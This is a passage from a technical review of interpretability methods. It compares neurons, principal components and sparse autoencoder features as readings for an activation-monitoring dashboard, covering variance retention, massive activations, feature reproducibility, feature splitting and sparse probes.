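A fair comparison would choose the neurons jointly on one set of images, for instance by greedy selection followed by swaps. It would then regress the whole layer on those neurons and compare the variance they retain on other images with that retained by the same number of PCs fitted to the first set. Repeating the regression with the highest-variance neurons would show how much of the published gap comes from omitting the regression and how much from choosing the neurons poorly. All of this takes little compute, since choosing 42 of the 4,096 neurons should take a few seconds.

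### Removing directions from the network

Dey and colleagues measured completeness a second way, by removing PCs from a layer one at a time, starting with the highest variance, and tracking the network's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. They then did the same with neurons. In most layers, removing PCs reduced accuracy more than removing neurons did.

This is good evidence that the leading PCs carry information the classifier uses, so a monitor that reads them would not be tracking noise. But the comparison with neurons has the same bias as the variance count, because the first k PCs contain at least as much variance as any k neurons, so removing them takes more out of the layer. A matched test would remove the same amount of variance in both cases.

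Redundancy can also make neurons look unimportant in a removal test, even though it lets a few of them serve as a good summary. Suppose ten neurons are near-copies of one signal. Removing one neuron leaves nine copies, so accuracy barely changes, while removing the PC they share deletes the signal. But reading just one of the ten gives nearly all the information the PC would have shown.

### Seeing a progression and naming it

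The claim that PCs are easier to interpret rests on the study with 22 participants, who had to tell an ordered row of images from a shuffled copy. Each row consisted of the image patches whose activation vectors were nearest to evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values along a PC or neuron. The advantage of PCs over neurons was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

If participants fail this test, that counts against any name for the direction, but passing is weaker evidence that a name is right. Suppose a row runs from dark photographs of animals to bright photographs of buildings. A participant who notices only the brightness will pick the right row, but the name "brightness" would wrongly predict the activation for a bright photograph of a dog. The study didn't ask participants to name a direction or to use a name to predict the activation for a new image.

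The method used to make the rows may also have favoured PCs. Along a neuron's axis, only that neuron's activation changes. In fc1, each of the 2,782 highest-variance neurons accounts for about 0.03% of the layer's variance on average, while each of the first 42 PCs accounts for about 1.9%. Even ten standard deviations from such a neuron's mean, the squared distance along its axis is only about 3% of the average squared distance between an image's vector and the layer's mean. The nearest patches therefore depend mostly on the other 4,095 neurons, which stay fixed, so the row can look random even if the neuron has a clear subject.

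In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a test that is closer to naming a pattern. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and a contrasting set of nine, then decided which of two new images shared the pattern of the first set. To succeed, they had to recognize the pattern in an image they hadn't seen, which a good label also lets people do. The researchers collected 16,835 responses from 481 people and controlled for a semantic confound they had found in earlier versions of the test.

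A study with far more participants compared neurons with dictionary elements rather than with PCs. It obtained the elements by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the activation matrix by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. In both image classifiers studied, ResNet50 and VGG16, people recognised the pattern more reliably for dictionary elements than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This supports the view that single neurons are a poor basis for interpretation, but leaves open whether PCs are a better one.

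Neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts matched by units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and found 80% fewer after applying a random rotation to the layer. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports directions that are more interpretable than individual neurons. Both findings can hold if neurons are more interpretable than most directions but less interpretable than the best ones. PCA also rotates the layer, but it chooses directions by variance alone rather than at random, so neither result shows how interpretable principal components are compared with neurons.

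Someone choosing twenty neurons from 4,096 for a monitor can discard those without a clear subject, so the average neuron is the wrong one to test. A better study would take twenty jointly selected neurons and twenty PCs, ask one group of people to name each one after seeing half of the images, and ask another group to use the names to predict which of the remaining images score high on each.

### Known dimensions that PCA missed

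A direct way to test whether PCs match nameable properties is to build a layer whose properties are known. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) did this in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, a workshop paper that preceded the AlexNet comparison. They used 28 Gabor filters, which respond to striped or edge-like patterns. The filters differed in the spacing of the stripes (frequency), their angle, and whether an edge runs from dark to light or light to dark (phase). The researchers recorded the filters' activations on photographs and reduced them to three or six components, then generated images along each component and judged whether one of the three properties changed.

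With either three or six components, PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for weighted sums that are statistically independent of one another, found all three properties. NMF found none of them.

The researchers repeated the comparison on the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier, using 16 components. Other researchers had already sorted the neurons of these layers by hand, which suggested seven properties to look for:

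| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Found by ICA | all 7 | all 7 |
| Found by PCA | 5 | 6 |
| Missed by PCA | Gabor frequency, green/red contrast | green/red contrast |

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components must be perpendicular, whereas ICA's need not be. But PCA may still have kept the information. The researchers used scikit-learn's ICA, which by default first reduces the data to the leading PCs and then recombines them. Three ICA components therefore retain the same variance as three PCs, and anyone who knows one set of readings can calculate the other. Apparently the angle was spread over several PCs, so none of them showed it clearly.

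The variance a set of components retains depends only on the space they span, so a monitor built on PCs can switch to ICA components that span the same space without losing any variance. The switch may make the components easier to name, since that depends on their directions within the space. However, each reading is still a weighted sum of many neurons, and people still have to look at examples to work out what it means.

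The researchers made these judgements themselves, knowing which properties they hoped to find. They acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and include the images in an appendix. They had good guesses only because early vision layers are so well understood. They note that it's unclear what the right answers would be for later layers.

### Neurons that stand in for a whole layer

To make networks smaller and easier to verify formally, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, kept some of the neurons in each layer and replaced each of the others with a weighted sum of the kept ones. This makes use of what the kept neurons predict about the others, which the AlexNet comparison leaves out. They fitted the weights by regression on recorded activations. If a deleted neuron is roughly 0.5 times neuron 2 plus 0.3 times neuron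 3, its outgoing weights are multiplied by 0.5 and added to those of neuron 2, and multiplied by 0.3 and added to those of neuron 3.

The neurons to keep were chosen in two ways. The first was backward elimination, run over all layers at once. The second kept the neurons with the highest variance, as in the AlexNet comparison, but with regression added.

The test networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). In networks with three layers of 100 neurons, accuracy on digits and clothing stayed fairly stable until about 60% of the neurons had been removed, and backward elimination was more accurate than variance ranking on both. On CIFAR-10, in networks with three layers of 2,500 neurons, variance ranking did slightly better, but accuracy did not stay as stable. In digit networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, variance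 ranking could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy.

Variance ranking does so well here that regression seems to matter more than careful selection when a large share of the neurons is kept. A comparison with DeepAbstract, an earlier method, supports this. DeepAbstract groups neurons with similar activations and keeps one from each group to represent only that group, while regression lets every kept neuron help to reconstruct every deleted one. On a digit network with three layers of 100 neurons, the regression method was more accurate than DeepAbstract at every size.

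Chau and colleagues recommend variance ranking because it is faster, averaging 1 second against 47 for backward elimination on a digit network of that size. Speed is a weaker reason to prefer it than those times suggest, because their elimination algorithm, as they describe it, recomputes the projection error for every candidate deletion, and update formulas like those for greedy selection avoid most of that work. Careful selection also matters more when only twenty neurons are kept. A set of 80 neurons out of 400 will probably include at least one from most groups of correlated neurons, but the top twenty by variance in a layer of thousands may not.

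On a digit network with five layers of 100 neurons, they also tried deleting 10 percentage points more neurons than intended, then restoring those whose reconstructions were furthest from their true values. The resulting network was more accurate than one cut directly to the same size. Swapping improves on greedy selection for a similar reason.

These results show that a subset of neurons can replace a whole layer in small classifiers. The main experiments compare this approach with other ways of removing neurons, so they don't show how it compares with PCs. Accuracy on digits is also a weak test of reconstruction, since a network can reconstruct its neurons poorly and still distinguish a 3 from an 8.

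### How concentrated language-model activations are

Small classifiers trained on easy tasks have redundancy to spare, and language models may not. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, measured how many PCs it takes to retain 99% of the variance in models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families. They used 10 million activation vectors for each type of activation. The answer depends strongly on where in the model one looks:

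| Type of activation | Share of all PCs needed for 99% of the variance | Share needed to recover 99% of the lost prediction performance (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | about 60% | 39.1% |
| MLP outputs | over 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | over 90% | 96.9% |

Attention layers move information between tokens, and attention outputs are what these layers add to the residual stream. The last column gives the number of PCs needed to recover at least 99% of the performance that the model loses when the activations are set to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration of attention outputs mainly to the matrix that each attention layer applies to its result, because this matrix strongly shrinks some directions.

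No set of neurons can capture more variance than the same number of top PCs, so these figures also set a minimum for how many neurons are needed. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates at each of these places. If 99% of the variance in the MLP outputs takes more than 90% of the PCs, it also takes more than 3,686 individual coordinates. All 4,096 coordinates together retain everything, so at this level coordinates need at most about 11% more readings than PCs. The choice between them hardly matters for anyone who needs a nearly perfect reconstruction, and both require too many readings to fit on a dashboard.

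The 99% figures are little help in predicting how much variance twenty readings would retain. A layer can have a few dominant PCs followed by a long, nearly flat tail, and the tail alone can push the number of PCs needed for 99% of the variance above 90% of the directions. Such a tail must hold enough variance to keep the first twenty PCs below about 90% of the total, but they could retain 80% or 5%. Wang and colleagues did not select individual coordinates, so their results don't show how close twenty jointly chosen ones would come to twenty PCs. Measuring that would require running the regression test used on AlexNet on held-out text. Attention outputs have the most concentrated variance, but they may not be the best place to start, because their coordinates are those of the residual stream, which are less likely to have nameable meanings.

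## Dictionary features against principal components in experiments

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations far better than PCA does with the same number of values per token, because an SAE picks different features for each token. This is consistent with the rule that no k readings retain more variance than k principal components, which applies when the same k readings are used for every token, as on a dashboard.

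Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and each token activates one of them, with every neuron active equally often and equally strongly. An SAE with 100 features and one active per token reconstructs the layer perfectly. Twenty PCs retain only 20% of the variance. Reading the same twenty SAE features on every token also retains 20%, because all twenty are zero on 80% of tokens.

An SAE's code must specify which features are active as well as their values. With 64 active features out of 3,072, this adds about 7 bits per active feature.

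### Sixty-four values per token

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three ways of summarising a token's residual stream vector in 64 numbers. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 PCs on every token. Adaptive PCA uses the 64 PCs with the largest squared readings on each token. The SAE has four times as many features as the layer has coordinates and keeps the 64 most active. The errors below exclude the first PC, for reasons given in the next subsection. Qwen-2.5-7B is a language model from Alibaba.

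| Variance left unexplained outside the first PC | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

The SAE did best in all nine models in this comparison. Choosing principal components separately for each token, instead of using a fixed set, closed 18 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between PCA and the SAE in GPT-2, and 10 points of the 32-point gap in Gemma-2-2B. The rest of the SAE's advantage comes from having more directions to choose from and from learning those directions.

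The fixed PCA column matters most for a monitor because it shows the most variance that any 64 fixed features could recover. In GPT-2, that limit is about 45% of the variance outside the first PC, and twenty features would recover less. In Pythia-6.9B, which had the worst result of the nine models, the limit for 64 features is about 26%.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the benefit of learning directions from the benefit of choosing among them for each input. It compares trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions stay frozen at random values, using vectors that summarise satellite data, one per pixel. With 16 active features per pixel, the trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained on one set of vectors, and the frozen version left 22%. On a second set, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. The frozen version did about as well as PCA on that set,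 so choosing from random directions for each pixel gained almost nothing there. These results suggest that a dictionary has to fit the data before choosing among its features helps much, although the vectors aren't a network's hidden activations.

In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) describe the accuracy an SAE gives up in exchange for features that people can label. Each combination of active features defines a region of activation space, within which the SAE is a linear map plus an offset. The most accurate scheme of this kind would run a separate PCA in every region, but the first principal component in one region would then be unrelated to the first in another, and no label could cover both. An SAE shares its features between regions, which makes it somewhat less accurate. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters, the SAE's error was higher than that of separate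 PCAs and lower than that of replacing each point with its cluster's centre.

### One component with nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan leave out the first PC because massive activations can make it dominate the other components. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Early MLP blocks produce them, and they draw attention in later layers to the tokens that have them. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have such oversized vectors. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first PC explained 70–99.9% of the variance.

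In Pythia-160M, the first PC's share of the variance grows over the first few layers, from 5% in the token embeddings to 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. In untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 4–5%.

An SAE that reconstructs this one component can score very well while missing much of the rest. Let w be the first PC's share of the variance. Then

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along the first PC) + (1 − w) × (unexplained outside it)

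In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first PC accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w), and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly. The SAE leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that remainder is only 0.112% of the total, so the SAE still explains 99.96% of the variance overall (1 − 0.33 × 0.00112).

The same problem affects a greedy selection that maximises variance retained. In the middle layer of GPT-2, where the first PC holds 97% of the variance, the first feature selected will almost certainly be one that tracks the massive activations. A subset could then retain more than 95% of the variance while giving only one useful reading. Comparing its variance with that of the same number of PCs would not reveal the problem, because twenty features that reproduced only the first PC would still retain at least 97% as much variance as twenty PCs.

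The first PC affects the model's predictions. Replacing it with its overall average raises Qwen's prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.58 to 8.44, and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. But replacing it with its average at the same position in the text leaves GPT-2's error at 3.93 and doesn't change Llama-3.1-8B's either. In those two models, a dashboard that displayed the first PC would mostly show how far into the text the token is. Qwen's error still rises to 4.44, so its first PC also carries information other than position.

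Researchers can subtract the first PC from the target before selecting features, then report the variance retained outside it. Dropping the first token of each text is simpler but works only for some models. It lowers the first PC's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen.

The size of this distortion varies among public SAEs. Delisle and Tan divided the share of variance left unexplained outside the first PC by the share left unexplained overall, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion. The median ratio was at most 1.05 for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2, and 2.1 for its successor, Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8, though removing the tokens with the largest vectors lowered the ratio to about 1.03. SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer, also had the problem, leaving 1.3% of the variance unexplained overall but 34%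 outside the first PC.

### Counting explained variance

Published figures for explained variance may not be comparable, because researchers compute it in at least three ways. The usual definition divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean. Some SAE software computes that ratio for each token and averages the ratios. A third method computes it for each neuron and averages over neurons, so a neuron that barely varies counts as much as one that varies widely.

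Suppose one token in ten has a massive activation, with a squared distance from the mean of 1,000 and a squared error of 10. The other nine each have a squared distance of 10 and a squared error of 4. The usual definition divides total squared error by total squared distance, which gives 46/1,090, so 4.2% of the variance is unexplained. Averaging the ten tokens' individual ratios gives 36%, because each ordinary token then counts as much as the one with the massive activation.

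K-means clustering, a simple baseline, at first appeared to match SAEs with more than 100 active features per token, because the comparison used different definitions of explained variance for the two methods. K-means groups tokens into clusters and replaces each activation vector with the centre of its cluster. Budd and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an autoencoder with one active feature per token, always at the same strength. After the definitions were corrected, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M, using as many clusters as the SAEs had features. Older SAE designs did about as well, and better ones exceeded 90%. These figures are informal and unreviewed.

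High explained variance is weak evidence that activations are sums of a few sparse features, because clustering can also achieve it without summing anything. Massive activations may weaken this evidence further. Delisle and Tan found that the first PC explains 82% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-70M. If the clustering experiment included the same kinds of tokens, thousands of clusters explained little more variance than one PC.

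### Features that another training run doesn't find

Someone who picks features from an SAE would want a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, to contain them too. Delisle and Tan count a feature as matched if the other SAE has a decoder direction whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. They rank features' importance by how much the model's prediction error rises when they set each feature to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random.

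Massive activations explain why the most important features did worse than random ones. A top-k SAE can reconstruct the first PC with one feature that points along it, or with several that point mostly in other directions and whose perpendicular parts cancel. For example, take two features whose squared cosine with the first PC is only 0.1 and whose perpendicular parts point in opposite directions. To reproduce a reading of 1, each fires at 1.58. Deleting both features leaves a squared error of 1, but deleting only one leaves 2.5, because nothing cancels the other's perpendicular part. The importance test deletes features one at a time, so it greatly overestimates the importance of both.

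Many sideways directions would work equally well, so each training run produces a different set. Delisle and Tan found 38–106 such features per dictionary, about 1% of the total. At most 2.6% of these features had a match in another run.

The features at the top of these rankings were also hard to label. In GPT-2, one language model wrote labels for the 100 most important features and another used them to predict when each feature fires. The average score was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 for 100 random features. When the two models swapped roles, the scores were 0.67 and 0.71, so the size of the gap depends on which model writes the labels and which one predicts.

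Several remedies raise the match rate, and two of them leave the SAE as it is. These results for GPT-2 come from separate experiments with slightly different settings:

| Change | Share of the top 50 with a match | New SAE needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–6% | – |
| Ignore the first token when measuring importance | 70% | No |
| Exclude features whose squared cosine with the first PC is 0.01 or more | 77.5% | No |
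| Train on activations with the first PC removed | 73% | Yes |
| Add a penalty on the size of feature activations | 95% | Yes |

The penalty works because the cancelling pair above needs a total activation of 3.16 to do what one aligned feature does with 1. Older SAEs that rely on such a penalty for their sparsity had match rates of 95–100% among the top 50 in every model. The top-k, batch top-k and JumpReLU designs had low match rates wherever the first PC held at least 93% of the variance. No design had low match rates in the two Gemma models.

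Training the SAE without the first PC, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, also improves the reconstruction. They subtract the component from each activation vector, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the result to the language model. A standard top-k SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on the first PC when a massive activation occurs, and bypass frees them. Bypass reduced the error outside the first PC by 34% in Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. In Qwen, the rise in prediction error from using the reconstruction also fell by 44%. Bypass uses one extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when the SAE had one feature fewer.

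Excluding the aligned features is the easier option for anyone using an existing SAE, and it removes at most 4% of the candidates. It also left more useful features on the list. When Delisle and Tan greedily chose five of the top 50 features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", the exclusion raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B and from 0% to 9% in GPT-2. The rate stayed at 0% in Pythia-160M and at about 65% in Gemma-2-2B.

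All of this concerns ranking by importance, and a greedy selection for variance should behave somewhat differently. The cancelling features all fire on the same few tokens, so their activations are similar, and once one is selected, the others add little variance. The selection would probably include one or two of these features rather than many, but which ones would still depend on the training run.

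None of the remedies makes a whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, only 44–68% of all features had a match, about the same as without it. Delisle and Tan cite work that found the subspaces spanned by features recur between runs much more reliably than individual features. Two dashboards built from different SAEs might therefore retain similar amounts of variance but have different lists of labels. A cautious user could train two SAEs and choose only from the features that match between them.

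*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a reason to expect more agreement when a sufficiently compact sparse dictionary describes the inputs, because it proves that such a dictionary is essentially unique. It predicts that features from small SAEs will persist in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different data will learn overlapping features. A match rate of about half fits the second prediction loosely, since many match rates would count as overlap. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many SAEs reconstruct an isolated one-dimensional signal exactly, so uniqueness fails for the first PC in a top-k SAE.

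### Concepts split over many features

Even a reproducible dictionary can represent one concept with many features. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this feature splitting to concepts that need more than one dimension. For instance, days of the week lie on a circle in some language models. Two PCs can describe every point on that circle, but an SAE that uses one feature at a time has to place features around it, each covering a short arc.

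The number of features an SAE needs grows quickly with the required accuracy and the dimension. To keep the squared error below 1% everywhere, an SAE that uses one feature at a time needs 32 features for a circle and at least 399 for the surface of a sphere. If it could use two features at once on the circle, or three on the sphere, it would need only a few.

The penalty on activation size discourages an SAE from representing a circle with two perpendicular features. For a point on the circle halfway between them, the penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if both features are used to reconstruct it, but only 1 if a single feature points straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that training can keep lowering the loss by moving from the two perpendicular features towards many features that each cover an arc. So although the penalty leads SAEs to learn consistent features for a one-dimensional signal,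 it also makes them split up a concept with several dimensions. But removing the penalty isn't enough to prevent splitting. In tests on artificial circles, spheres and spirals, all five standard SAE designs, including top-k, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of features.

Greedy selection undervalues a concept that is split across several features. If 32 features each cover an equal arc of the circle, any one of them retains about 3% of the circle's variance when a monitor reads it on every token. Twenty retain between 62% and 85%, depending on which arcs are missing, while two PCs retain all of it. If the circle accounts for 20% of the layer's variance, each feature accounts for only about 0.6% at the first selection step, so it ranks below an unsplit concept that accounts for 1%.

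Fragments with nearly parallel decoder directions need not have similar activations. If the arcs don't overlap, each fragment fires on its own tokens and the selection may need many of them. If the arcs overlap, neighbouring fragments have correlated activations, which weakens the guarantees that depend on σ when the best subset contains such neighbours. The covariances that the greedy program already computes can distinguish the two cases, but decoder directions alone can't.

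Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is an SAE whose units are small groups of directions instead of single directions. One group can cover a whole circle or sphere, and the training penalty applies to groups. They report less splitting and more interpretable features on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, with about half the usual training data. A monitor could select groups instead of features and display how strongly each group fires. This would show that a day of the week is present, but the display would also need to include the position within the group to show which day.

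Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out a related difficulty in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*: a standard SAE's encoder computes all feature activations in one step, which works reliably only if the decoder directions are close to perpendicular. They built an SAE that picks one feature, subtracts its contribution from the vector, then picks the next from what remains. This applies the logic of greedy column selection to one input at a time. On handwritten digits, it reconstructed better than four standard designs at every sparsity level, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew while the others levelled off.

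Its dictionary contained more directions that were similar to each other than the other dictionaries did, but the features it picked for any one digit overlapped less. A fixed dashboard would still have to draw on those similar directions, but it would lose the reduced overlap, which comes from picking features separately for each input. Greedy selection would have to choose from a pool with more near-copies and find features that complement each other across all inputs at once.

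### What the dictionary leaves out

Features selected from an SAE can only capture what the SAE represents, so its reconstruction errors matter too. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these errors, which are the differences between activation vectors and their reconstructions, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which also removes massive activations on the first token.

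The first test used linear regression to predict the SAE's error from the activation vector. This should fail if the SAE missed only unpredictable noise. Instead, the regression explained about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs, and 70–95% of the variation in the error's size. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. This part of the error is easier for a monitor to address than the rest, because neurons and PCs are linear readings. Adding them to the candidate pool would let greedy selection use one wherever the dictionary has a gap. A PC would reintroduce a reading that mixes every neuron, though one or two such readings among twenty might be acceptable.

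The other part of the error stayed roughly constant as SAEs in the middle layers grew wider with the same number of active features per token. A wider dictionary would therefore probably not remove it, at least over the range of sizes that Engels and colleagues tested. Choosing the active features more carefully for each token reduced it only slightly. New SAEs trained on this part alone reconstructed it less well and produced less interpretable features, but it still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

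### Testing a fixed subset

No published experiment appears to jointly select k dictionary features, fit a regression on them and compare the result with k principal components. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes close. It sorts an SAE's features by importance and keeps only the first G for every input. But it uses the SAE's original decoder, which can't retain more variance than a fresh regression on the same features. It also scores each feature separately, so two features that carry the same information can both rank near the top.

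A proper test would need little new tooling. It could use the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, for which public SAEs exist, and about a million tokens of text. Researchers would remove the first PC from the target, then use greedy selection followed by swaps to choose sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 features. They would fit the regression weights on the same text and measure the variance retained on other documents. The variance retained by the same number of PCs would be the upper limit, and a comparison with the same number of jointly selected neurons would show whether the dictionary helps.

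A further comparison with features from an SAE with frozen random directions would show how much of the performance comes from learning, as in the satellite study. Repeating the selection with a second SAE trained from a different random start would show whether the labels on the dashboard still apply after retraining. The whole procedure should also be run once without the badly labelled features, since a monitor would use only the remaining ones.

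The size of the dictionary will probably have a large effect. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, about 3,000 features are in use and 64 fire on each token, so the average feature fires on about 2% of tokens. If we monitor twenty average features, none of them will fire on at least 57% of tokens. In the dictionaries of 73,728 features that Korznikov and colleagues trained, that share was above 90%. A small dictionary should therefore do better in this test, even though a large one reconstructs better when it can choose features for each token. However, a small dictionary's features may be broader and harder to label precisely.

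Dictionary selection is a compromise between a fixed list and a free choice. It chooses a limited set of directions from a pool, then reconstructs each input from a few members of that set. A monitor might track 200 features this way and display only the 20 most active on each token. Fujii (2018), in *Fast greedy algorithms for dictionary selection with generalized sparsity constraints*, notes that the objective isn't submodular and that even computing its value for one set is NP-hard in general. His greedy algorithm still did better than earlier selection methods, and it came close to methods that learn their directions from scratch while taking less time.

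Such a display draws on 200 features, so it could exceed the limit that 20 principal components set for 20 fixed readings. A program could easily handle the changing list, but a person would have to learn 200 labels instead of 20 and notice which ones had appeared.

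## Selecting features that predict a known property

When a monitor has a known target, such as French text, we can label examples and choose the features that best predict the labels. A feature can predict the labels very well even if it captures almost none of the layer's variance.

### A signal with 0.1% of the variance

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with a total variance of 1,000, and half of the tokens are French. Neuron 1's activation is +1 on French tokens and −1 on the others, so its variance is 1, or 0.1% of the total. The other 99 neurons have a variance of about 10.1 each and vary independently of the language. The first 99 PCs therefore give neuron 1 no weight.

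| Readings | Variance retained | Accuracy at detecting French |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 PCs | 20.2% | 50% |
| First 99 PCs | 99.9% | 50% |
| Neuron 1 | 0.1% | 100% |

Greedy selection for variance would choose neuron 1 last.

Qwen-2.5-7B comes close to this artificial case. Its first PC holds about 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer. Delisle and Tan used linear regression to predict how common the current token is. The first PC explained none of the variation in token frequency, to three decimal places, while the activations without that PC explained 92% of it.

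They also trained classifiers on four labelled data sets, two of positive and negative reviews, one of news in four topics and one of texts expressing six emotions. Across eight language models, classifiers given only the first PC labelled 38–40% of the texts correctly on average, compared with about 35% for random guessing. Removing the first PC from the full activation vector changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model.

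A property that causes a lot of variance will show up in the leading PCs, so PCs can still work well for some properties.

### Rules for choosing a sparse probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons or dictionary features. Finding the best set of k is NP-hard, as it is for reconstruction, so most researchers use a quick rule to select the neurons or features and then train the classifier on the ones it selects.

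Four neurons are enough to show how the rules differ. Let s be +1 on French tokens and −1 on the others, and let N and M be independent noise with bell-shaped distributions and variances of 9 and 4:

| Neuron | Reading | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | s + N | 63% |
| B | N | 50% |
| C | s + M | 69% |
| D | a copy of C | 69% |

A and B are a suppressor pair: A minus B is s, so together they classify every token correctly. Most rules don't find this pair:

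| Rule | Pair chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in class means | any two of A, C and D | 69–73% |
| Mutual information | C and D | 69% |
| L1 penalty | C (or D) and A | 73% |
| Greedy forward selection | C (or D) and A | 73% |
| Exact search | A and B | 100% |

The difference in class means compares a neuron's average on French tokens with its average on other tokens. It is very fast to compute, but it depends on the neuron's units and doesn't account for noise. A, C and D tie with a difference of 2, and B comes last with a difference of 0.

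Mutual information measures how much a neuron's reading reduces uncertainty about the label. It takes noise into account, so it ranks C above A. It can also detect a neuron that takes extreme values of either sign on French and stays near zero otherwise, although a linear probe couldn't use that neuron. Like the difference in means, it scores every neuron separately, so it selects both copies of the same signal and assigns no value to B.

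An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the classifier's loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The classifier is fit to all the neurons together, so a second copy of C adds nothing. But A and B need large weights of opposite sign, which increase the penalty. If the neurons have equal variance after scaling, C or D gets a nonzero weight first, then A, then B.

Greedy forward selection works as it does for reconstruction, except that the target is the labels. It again starts with C or D and then adds A. A third step would add B and reach 100%, after which the program could drop C without loss. Here too, it helps to select slightly more features than intended and then try removing or swapping some.

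Exact search compares all pairs and finds A and B. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs and about 700 billion triples, so checking every set soon becomes impractical. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which can prove that a set is the best without checking every alternative, but this is feasible only for small k.

For larger k, the researchers in the same study used a form of backward elimination. They trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained the probe on them and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. On the four neurons this would find A and B, because C and D add nothing to a probe that already reads A and B. To save time, however, the researchers started both methods with a filter that kept only the neurons with the largest difference in class means. This filter can discard a neuron like B before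 the search begins, and the proof of optimality then covers only the neurons that passed the filter.

### What sparse probes found in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied sparse probes to MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study covered more than 100 properties, including grammar, programming languages and facts about people, and varied k, the number of neurons each probe could use, from 256 down to 1.

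Some neurons responded almost only to one property. For example, one neuron fired almost only on French text. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French by 8%, with little effect on other languages. Doing the same in the largest model raised the error on French by only 0.2%.

In early layers, sparse probes often needed several polysemantic neurons, each of which responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", the researchers found three such neurons whose sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. A dashboard could display that sum under a clear name, even though the name would not accurately describe any of the three neurons individually.

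The examples without the property matter as much as those with it. If politicians' names are compared only with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician detector. If they are compared only with other people's names, a neuron that responds to politics in general will too. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for scientific paper titles. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases detected.) Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of the tokens on which it fired. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that the test hardly included them.

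Precision and recall help diagnose such mismatches. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the label, or several things at once, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

Dictionary features have the same problem. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B on a first-letter task. For each letter, they took the smallest feature that fired on at least 70% of the words beginning with it. That feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", apparently because it represented a "b" near the start of the word.

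### Comparing selection rules on SAE features

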